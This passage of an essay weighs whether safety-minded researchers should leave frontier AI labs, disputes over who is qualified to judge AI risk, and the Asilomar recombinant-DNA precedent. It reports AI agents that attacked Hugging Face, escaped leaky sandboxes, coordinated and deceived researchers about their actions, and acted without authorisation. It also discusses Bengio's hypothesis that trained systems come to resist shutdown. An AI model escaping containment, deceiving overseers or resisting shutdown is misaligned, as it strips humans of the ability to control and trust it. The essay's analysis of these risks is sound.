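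But he doesn't think the race is inevitable. "This is technology that we are choosing to build," he writes. He joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, because he doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what is going on inside them. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants more disclosure, stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and independent checks on whether companies follow their own safety rules.

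This is a better answer to the trap than just leaving. The researcher in the invented example moves to a job that has no effect on the risk, whereas Benton is going to work on the conditions that make slowing down alone dangerous. He doesn't claim that his colleagues are wrong to stay. He still leaves much to others, including the public, which has to demand all this, and the law, under which companies that agreed to hold back together might face antitrust claims.

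### Bengio's letter

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" and begins with his own record. For a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time.

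Bengio's excuse was that someone else would solve the problem, while Hinton's was that someone else would have caused it. With either excuse, a researcher could carry on. Bengio gave his up after ChatGPT came out and decided to devote his work to reducing the risks. He also wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier, and so accepts more responsibility for past research than anyone does in the September statements.

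His confession is relevant to everyone who thinks they are more careful than their replacement would be. Nobody can measure the difference in care, the person estimating it wants to keep her job, and a small error in her own favour can change her decision from leaving to staying.

Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay. He concedes there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. But he rejects the race as a reason to continue. Americans say China must not win, and each American company says that only it would deploy the technology morally. Bengio answers that neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build it safely, and that it matters much less who wins if all of them are likely to fail.

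This is a strong reply to the active form, provided the labs are about equally unprepared. If one has a 10% chance of disaster and another has 20%, neither is safe, but it still matters which one is ahead. Bengio also writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. That is stricter than the ordinary standard of recklessness, and it can't settle whether a researcher should leave, because leaving doesn't reduce the risk to zero either.

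He has an interest in the answer, because last year he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He tells his readers that it lacks time and "people like you". He is open about this interest, and LawZero gives his readers another place they could work. But he doesn't say how a researcher should weigh what she could do there against the information and influence she would give up.

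He also quotes Coxon telling *Time* that people at work had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. The excuse form of the argument has become a habit here, and it is self-fulfilling because people who regard the race as inevitable don't try to stop it.

### Asking governments to end the race

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies when Simon Willison looked at it. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and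 governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

That is a fair description of the five labs' problem, and a verifiable agreement is the right kind of solution because it would let a lab slow down without letting a rival get ahead. But the signatories asked for tools rather than a slowdown, and none of them promised to do anything differently by signing, so their statement counts as voicing concern under the definition used here.

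The signatories also differ in how much they can slow the race. A junior engineer who says that she can't is right, but the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Amodei, who have a good deal of say over how fast their companies go. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came nearest to admitting this when he added a comment that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote instead that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but a company that is unwilling to stop may still be able to.

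Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. So a lab can stop for a while on its own, but it may not stop for long, since Nolan also reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

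Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days after Coxon resigned. He argues for slowing down because AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He says every frontier company, not just OpenAI, should behave as if that incident had happened to them. His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff with the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, with governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

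The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to alone, and by November it had begun working with them. This counts as taking responsibility, because it exposes the company's work to people it doesn't employ. Amodei sees the pace itself as the main source of danger, but he leaves it mostly to collective action. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. The objection has some force, because the leading company loses less from an agreed slowdown. Amodei himself presents such a slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

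### Defences of staying

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest published defence of building AI from inside the industry. In it, Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the company aims to show that careful practices are possible and to get the rest of the industry to adopt them, which he calls a race to the top. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this.

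If this strategy works, it strengthens the case for staying, because a careful lab also makes its rivals more careful. It then matters less whether the careful lab wins, because the labs differ less. The evidence that it works is Amodei's own impression of what happened. He admits the main drawback, which is that the strategy works best for a leader and "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

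He rejects racing between companies but accepts it between countries. He writes that stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is the active form of the argument again, with China in place of a careless rival lab. It may be correct, but it raises the same questions about how much more careful the United States would be and whether China would accept a deal. To his credit, he wants the United States to pursue one.

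In November, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, disputed the idea that a lab may race because it races more safely. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he has no confident answer about what is right in such circumstances, but argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances". This seems right. A lab that says it keeps going only because of the race should be trying to end the race in ways outsiders can check, even when that hurts the lab.

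The case for an individual researcher staying is strongest in jobs where judgement matters more than speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). A careless person in that job could do a lot of harm, and leaving it empty would probably not delay the next model much. The case is weaker for someone who makes training faster, because a careless replacement would probably do less harm and an empty post would delay the next model more.

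Staying also does more good if the company lets its staff speak. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them in 2026, and there are competing accounts of why. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they tell the company's oversight bodies that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and need to work closely with outside experts. That is Bengio's real reason to stay, and all three had acted on it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the July letter made popular, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They now fear that their former colleagues are afraid to speak. A researcher who stays for her influence has to ask how much of it she would keep after her first serious disagreement with her employer, especially where the law gives her little protection.

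## Disputes over who is qualified to judge AI risk

Researchers who warn about AI, whether they stay at a lab or leave it, depend on other people taking them seriously. Suppose one of them tells a colleague that her training method could produce agents that hide what they are doing. The colleague has to test the claim, rebut it or change her method if she thinks it is scientific, but she can ignore it if she thinks it comes from a crank or a salesman.

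A dispute about who is an expert also concerns who has to respond. It affects blame for negligence too, because a field that dismisses a warning as unscientific expects its members to notice less. But excluding people isn't always a way to avoid responding. The Edinburgh anatomists who shut out the phrenologists were right that bumps on the skull don't reveal character.

### Three winners of the same prize

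Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio think AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun doesn't, but none of them can plausibly accuse the others of not understanding neural networks.

Bojić (2025), in *Risk and Responsibility at the Frontier of AI*, compared six long interviews, an older and a newer one each with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, to see whether their views had changed. Hinton's were from 2023 and 2025 and Bengio's from 2024 and 2025, but both of LeCun's were from 2024. Bojić sorted what they said about risks, benefits, regulation and their own feelings using 48 codes, grouped into seven themes.

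He found 28 passages from Hinton on superintelligence, extinction and alignment but only five from LeCun, in none of which LeCun endorsed a risk of extinction. Bengio mentioned extinction or the replacement of our species ten times, and his timeline shortened from 5–20 years in the first interview to 2–10 in the second. LeCun agreed that machines would eventually be smarter than people, but argued that they would dominate us only if they had "hard-wired drives" to do so, which engineers could simply leave out. Hinton and Bengio wanted strong global regulation, while LeCun worried that too much regulation would stifle open research. Hinton and Bengio also spoke of duty and regret, but LeCun showed no comparable distress.

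The counts are weak evidence of how much each man worries. An interviewer who asks Hinton about losing control will get more passages about it, and Bojić reports no adjustment for the questions or the length of the interviews. He also did all the coding himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. In his conclusion, he says Hinton and Bengio urged "compute passports" for large training runs, but his results include no such proposal from either of them, and the idea seems to be his own. The broad contrast between the three men is more reliable, because they have all repeated their positions since.

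### The same incident, explained three ways

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave the three men a real event to disagree about. LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs, said in October that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks the incidents were totally preventable, which places much of the responsibility on the people who built the sandboxes.

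Hinton accepts part of this account. In an interview described by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he pointed out that the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw. But they also worked together and deceived the researchers about what they had done, and the insecure sandbox that let them out doesn't explain that deception.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio tries to explain the deception. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely, and afterwards it behaves as if it were still pursuing the rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a system may act to preserve itself even though nobody gave it that aim. If this is right, engineers can't prevent the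 dangerous drive just by choosing not to build it in, as LeCun suggests they can.

Bengio calls these ideas hypotheses. He expects such behaviour to get more severe as models become more capable, unless developers train them differently. LeCun or other researchers could test this by giving harmless tasks to a series of increasingly capable agents and checking whether the stronger ones resist shutdown more often. If they didn't, that would be evidence against Bengio's explanation.

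### What each man treats as good science

As Gieryn would expect, each of the three emphasises different characteristics of science. LeCun emphasises working systems. He treats a danger as a fault that engineers can find and fix, which excludes catastrophes caused by machines that nobody has built. This is a sensible way to treat most technology, but it works badly if the first serious fault leaves nobody able to fix it.

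In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told the diplomats that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. He also wanted developers to show such experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. On his view, the company has to show that a model is safe, so critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous. LeCun would presumably reply that nobody can prove that a system is safe before building it.

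Hinton relies more on precaution and theoretical argument. He has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science" and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

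Huang is right about the number. Hinton himself has said that such estimates are "all just gut feelings", according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. But if nobody can estimate the risk well, nobody has scientific grounds for putting it near zero either, and LeCun's confidence is also a gut feeling. The bus example also makes the decision look easier than it is, because a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas delaying AI may delay new medicines. Hinton accepts that those benefits could be immense.

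Huang's complaint about Hinton's predictions is unfair. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and hospitals were still short of them years later. But he also backed neural networks through decades when they were out of favour, which must be one of the field's better predictions.

Prizes can't settle who is qualified to judge AI risk. According to Fortune (2026), when the Nobel committee called to give Hinton the physics prize, he wondered about the odds of it going to "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science". Judging AI risk takes some knowledge of neural networks, but also of computer security, institutions and how people behave under commercial pressure. All three men are experts in neural networks, but their Turing Awards don't recognize expertise in the other subjects.

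### Ethics and safety

People who study the harms of AI also question each other's standing. AI ethics researchers mostly study harm AI already causes, such as discrimination, while AI safety researchers mostly study what more capable systems might do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the term "boundary work" for disputes about who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

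A comparison of 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers found that the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with risks that might come from new capabilities. Both sets covered transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The selection of papers probably exaggerates the divide, because the ethics papers came from two conferences and the safety papers came largely from a list of labs and individual researchers. The safety set also excluded work on specific applications such as electrical grids.

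In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Direct harm to society came up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Much of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, so most papers about such harms would have counted as ethics. They acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision. But a fixed definition can't explain why safety research grew so much.

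Each side has tried to make the other's subject look unimportant or disreputable. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we're all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace much of the safety movement's thinking to eugenics.

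Neither argument refutes the claim it is aimed at. Extinction would be worse than a biased parole system, but a company can test for both risks, and prisoners are entitled to fair treatment in the meantime. Even if some people who worried about superintelligence had repugnant ideas about intelligence, we can't infer from that whether an agent will break out of its sandbox.

The boundary affects responsibility in practice. In a frontier safety policy, a company commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities and applying safeguards at stated thresholds. Most of these policies have no threshold for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. If a model starts treating Black users worse, discrimination law may still apply, but the typical safety policy does not require anyone to act, because discrimination is considered a separate subject from safety.

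Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn about a friendlier division of work, in which one group handles fairness, another handles alignment, and nobody studies how the two interact. Researchers divided this way could easily miss flattery by chatbots. Bengio blames it on training that rewards whatever human raters approve of, which is a concern for safety researchers. It also concerns ethics researchers, because a chatbot that confirms a troubled person's false beliefs is already doing harm.

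In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. If they're right, someone who knows how hospitals adopt new equipment may be a better judge of what happens next than someone who invented a training method.

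In the view of Kapoor and his co-authors, finding superintelligence far-fetched doesn't excuse a researcher from thinking about the effects of a transformative technology. But slow adoption offers little protection against an agent that escapes from its developer. Society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks, would help in such a case. Building it, however, falls largely on people who didn't make the technology, so developers shouldn't treat it as a substitute for their own precautions.

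### Whether the warnings are marketing

When AI companies warn of danger, critics often attack their motives instead of their competence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this charge. Companies may talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or to get rules that only a few large companies could satisfy. The last would be regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The think tank R Street considers this a big risk of attempts to regulate AI.

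Alexander thinks all three stories are "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent. (Answers are much less alarming in surveys where the question is asked differently.) Some people also risked a lot of money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although it could have cost him $2 million in shares.

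His best evidence concerns Dario Amodei, who took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies could cooperate. It is very hard to believe he made up the danger to sell a product his company released years later.

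But Alexander's evidence concerns where the belief came from, and a sincere belief can still be useful to a company. Amodei's record doesn't show why Anthropic publicises a particular danger in a particular month, or why it favours one law over another. The scientists Gieryn studied also said things they believed, and chose which of those things to say to suit the occasion. The worries of outside experts make the warnings more credible, but they are little evidence of the motives of anyone inside the company.

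The critics' evidence about motives is no better. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that the warnings were the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that by late November LeCun was writing that Amodei had always hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". People can deceive themselves in ways that suit them, but only the charge of delusion implies that Amodei believes his warnings, so LeCun should say which he means. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a ban.

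Anthropic's prospectus for potential investors also acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, so the acknowledgement may be there only to meet that requirement, though a critic could read it as boasting and a supporter as candour.

Critics also cannot infer someone's motive for supporting a rule from who would benefit from it. In his UN speech, Bengio asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one. He has no frontier lab to protect, and he can favour such rules because he thinks they would make people safer. Amodei can favour them for the same reason. Better evidence of motive would be whether Anthropic supports rules that would cost it more than its rivals, and whether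 it keeps supporting them when they are about to pass.

Almost everyone in this argument has something to gain. Huang sells chips to AI companies, and Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* quotes him as saying that the "doomer narrative" isn't helpful to the industry. LeCun runs a company. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany in September. Interests can also make people worry too little. Bengio says this happened to him when he wanted to carry on with work he loved.

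People can judge whether a warning is true, and whether the company is acting on it, without first settling the question of motives. A company can give an honest warning and still use it as an excuse. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he is glad Anthropic talks about the dangers but isn't convinced by its argument for carrying on in case China gets there first.

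### Telling a fair challenge from an evasion

Some people are unqualified to judge particular risks, and it should be possible to say so. I suggest that a challenge to someone's competence is fair if the challenger is willing to apply the same standard to people who reach the opposite conclusion, and accepts that somebody still has to answer the question.

Huang's objection to Hinton's figure is fair if he objects equally to confident reassurance. He also said that labs should not ship AI they can't control, so he does leave them with something to answer for. Silva and Oduro's point that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics is a fair challenge, because researchers could respond by studying people who use the systems. Tegmark's remark fails the second condition because, on his view, nobody needs to deal with surveillance until we have dealt with extinction. Tracing safety research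 to eugenics also fails it if the aim is to avoid discussing whether agents are dangerous.

LeCun has criticized both AI safety researchers' motives and OpenAI's sandboxes. He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually "have an agenda to push" and that those who belong to effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia". If having an agenda disqualified people from judging AI risk, his own company and his long campaign for open models would disqualify him too, and nobody would have to explain why the agents hid what they did. His criticism of the sandboxes is much better because any security engineer could check it, whatever they think about extinction, and OpenAI would have to explain why it built them that way.

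## Recombinant DNA: what biologists took on and what they set aside

In the 1970s, molecular biologists also had to decide who was qualified to judge a new danger and who had to respond to it. Although nobody had been hurt, they asked one another to stop some of their experiments, and the field stopped them. By the definition used here, they took responsibility. But they also chose which consequences to discuss, and historians have criticised them for leaving others out.

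### One student's experiment

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), when Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he is well informed about these events but not neutral.

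Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. By 1972 Mertz had found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA, and she had a good chance of being the first to clone a gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that she destroyed the molecules instead of putting them into bacteria. She thought society should decide whether such discoveries would benefit it.

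Someone else soon did what Mertz had declined to do. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned frog genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Morrow had seen what happened to Mertz's project and chose frog genes partly because they were less likely to raise safety concerns. Her refusal may not have delayed cloning for long, which seems to support the replaceability argument, but it probably made the first experiments safer.

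### The two letters

In June 1973 Boyer told a conference on nucleic acids how easily researchers could now join DNA. Two younger scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and most of those attending voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Söll (1973) warned the Academy's president that certain hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested forming a committee to study the problem. The participants also agreed to publish the letter.

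The Academy asked Berg to take charge. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as plasmids, small rings of DNA found in bacteria. The signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

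Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signers of what became known as the Berg letter. They had motives besides caution. According to the journalist John Lear, whose book Fredrickson cites, Cohen worried that a committee without plasmid experts would harm his area of research, and he threatened to write a separate letter before Berg invited him to sign.

Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists universally observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine reports the same in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A French government agency imposed similar limits when it reviewed grants, so compliance was not voluntary everywhere. Earlier, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had wanted anyone who received his hybrid viruses to sign a memorandum accepting certain precautions, but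 some who signed did not keep to it. The moratorium may have worked better than this private agreement because it was public and temporary, and because it stopped competitors at the same time.

### Matching precautions to risks

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. After three days of mostly technical talks, they voted to let most of the research resume with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the Berg letter seven months before. When Watson called for an end to the moratorium, Singer asked him what had changed.

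The organisers set out the scheme in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Researchers would estimate how dangerous an experiment might be and then match it with an equivalent level of containment:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
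| Low | Putting DNA from frogs or other cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves; lower air pressure inside the laboratory; weakened bacteria |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers; treatment of waste and exhaust air; rigorously tested weakened organisms |

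The organisers wanted researchers to put off a few experiments, those involving DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Physical containment, such as air locks and filters, fails if somebody carries a germ out on a sleeve. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment, which uses bacteria and viruses that can hardly survive outside the laboratory. The organisers expected this to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". It also gave researchers an incentive to develop safer organisms, because a well-tested weakened strain might let a laboratory do without some expensive physical barriers.

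The scheme required the scientist in charge of each project to explain the hazards to staff before starting, train them for emergencies and decide whether the experiment needed more protection than the general rules provided. These duties are role responsibilities, but they cover part of the general duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk.

The weak point was the estimate of risk, which the organisers admitted would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause them. They admitted they had too little. The challenge was fair because the panel could respond by finding people who knew more, and the final statement did call for collaboration with specialists in bacterial infection.

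### How the rules took effect

The participants at Asilomar had no power to enforce their recommendations, but the NIH could set conditions on the research it funded. Its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The National Institutes of Health (1976) released full guidelines on June 23 of that year, which applied at once to its own laboratories and to everyone working under its grants and contracts. University biosafety committees checked that researchers followed them, while the national committee advised on how to classify experiments and when to change the rules.

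The guidelines were not law. Other federal agencies later adopted them too, and an agency could enforce them against researchers who received federal funds (Congressional Research Service, 1982). For a university biologist who depended on grants, they were little different from a law in practice. This is probably the main reason they outlasted the excitement of Asilomar.

The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed few special precautions. Scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. The Asilomar organisers had always meant the rules to be strictest at the beginning and to change as people learned more. In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that researchers had done millions of experiments without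 any documented hazard to public health.

Scientists with an interest in looser rules helped to loosen them, which a critic could hold against them. But they had also helped to write the strict rules when they knew less, and the new evidence supported the change. Fredrickson warns against judging the people at Asilomar by the later safety record, which they didn't have. His warning applies both to critics who call the precautions excessive and to admirers who credit Asilomar with preventing disasters.

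### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the conference by excluding the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of the new techniques. According to the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose history Yi draws on, Baltimore excluded human engineering because it raised ethical and political questions that could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. Commercial use received little more than a warning that large-scale applications might cause serious problems in the longer term.

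Commercial interests were already involved before the conference. In November 1974, after the Berg letter, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg knew about the application and feared that publicity would derail the safety talks. Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, later recalled asking Cohen about it at Asilomar and getting no answer. Cohen's defence was that he would not gain personally and that income from publicly funded research should go to a university, not to companies.

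In 1974, the Stanford official handling the patent wrote that the main safeguard against misuse was scientists' conduct, not patent rights. In 1976, when colleagues criticised the patent, Cohen argued that Stanford could use it to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. The two positions are compatible, since the official had also promised to manage the invention carefully. But the patent's safety benefits became more prominent when its owners needed to defend it, as Gieryn's account of boundary-work would predict.

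Krimsky also criticised how the organisers chose participants and handled dissent. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not invite him. Signer and eight other members of the activist group Science for the People sent an open letter calling for public participation and a longer moratorium. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. But Berg had invited Jonathan Beckwith, another signatory, who did not attend, so the critics were partly responsible for their own absence.

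Berg and Singer answer that they deliberately left out the ethics and law of genetic engineering because there was too little time and it was premature to consider applications that were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". That was a reasonable view of human genetic engineering in 1975, though a doctor tried a crude form of it only five years later. Berg and Singer's article says little about why Asilomar also neglected commerce. They do not offer the same reason, and it would be a poor one, since one of the participants already had a patent pending.

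A better defence is that a wider agenda might have prevented any agreement. One of the four lawyers at Asilomar helped to bring many of the leaders back 25 years later. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he writes that they concluded the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers narrowed the questions to safety. Krimsky himself accepted that opening up the process would have risked losing control of the issues.

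Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, scholars of science and society, are more concerned with how people have used Asilomar since. In Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, they call the celebrated version of the meeting "Asilomar-in-memory", a myth that gets in the way of rethinking how science relates to democracy. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, similarly argues that the meeting's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. Others, including AI researchers who met at the same centre in 2017, have treated the meeting as a model.

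This criticism and the organisers' defence are compatible. Specialists may need a narrow agenda to agree on how to handle bacteria next month, but that doesn't make them the right people to decide what everyone else may discuss. The organisers could have said who should take up human engineering, weapons and commerce, and when. Instead, they postponed those subjects without making anyone responsible for returning to them.

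### Fear of legislators and lawyers

Concern about safety clearly came first. Berg postponed Mertz's experiment in 1971, years before anyone proposed a law, and he had a recent example of biologists accidentally exposing the public to a virus. In the early 1960s, researchers had found SV40 in some batches of polio vaccine. No increase in cancer had shown up among recipients, but nobody could rule one out.

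At an earlier meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. Watson replied that the victims could easily be people who had no connection to the experiments and would get no credit for them. Watson's answer is the better one, because the people in danger had not agreed to the risk.

By 1975 many participants were also worried about losing control of their research. Roger Dworkin, a lawyer who spoke at the conference, recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) that he repeatedly heard people say it was crucial to avoid outside control. Some hoped that strict rules of their own would make legislation unnecessary. But Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, worried that one panel's strict recommendations would become legislation, and he later voted against the final statement.

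The lawyers held their main session the evening before the final vote. Dworkin told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone, and that a federal workplace safety agency might get involved. This would have been obvious to lawyers, but it shocked the scientists. He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep outsiders away. The drafters worked most of the night, and the next day several told him that the legal discussion had made a "major impact" on the statement.

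That is direct evidence, but it comes from the man who gave the warning. Dworkin also complains that the organisers left policy until it was too late for the lawyers to have much influence, which is hard to reconcile with a major impact. In Fredrickson's more limited account, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. The panels had already proposed most of the containment measures by then, so liability probably explains the drafters' urgency, and perhaps how few people voted no, better than it explains the rules. It cannot explain the moratorium, which began seven months earlier.

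Dworkin doesn't accuse the organisers of bad faith. They had delayed their own work, invited opponents and the press, and risked angering their colleagues. But he thinks scientists should not have the final say over rules for scientists, because even an honest decision will look self-interested. He also notes that nobody at Asilomar considered whether to give up recombinant DNA research entirely. The techniques already existed, and the participants discussed only how to use them.

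### The Cambridge hearings

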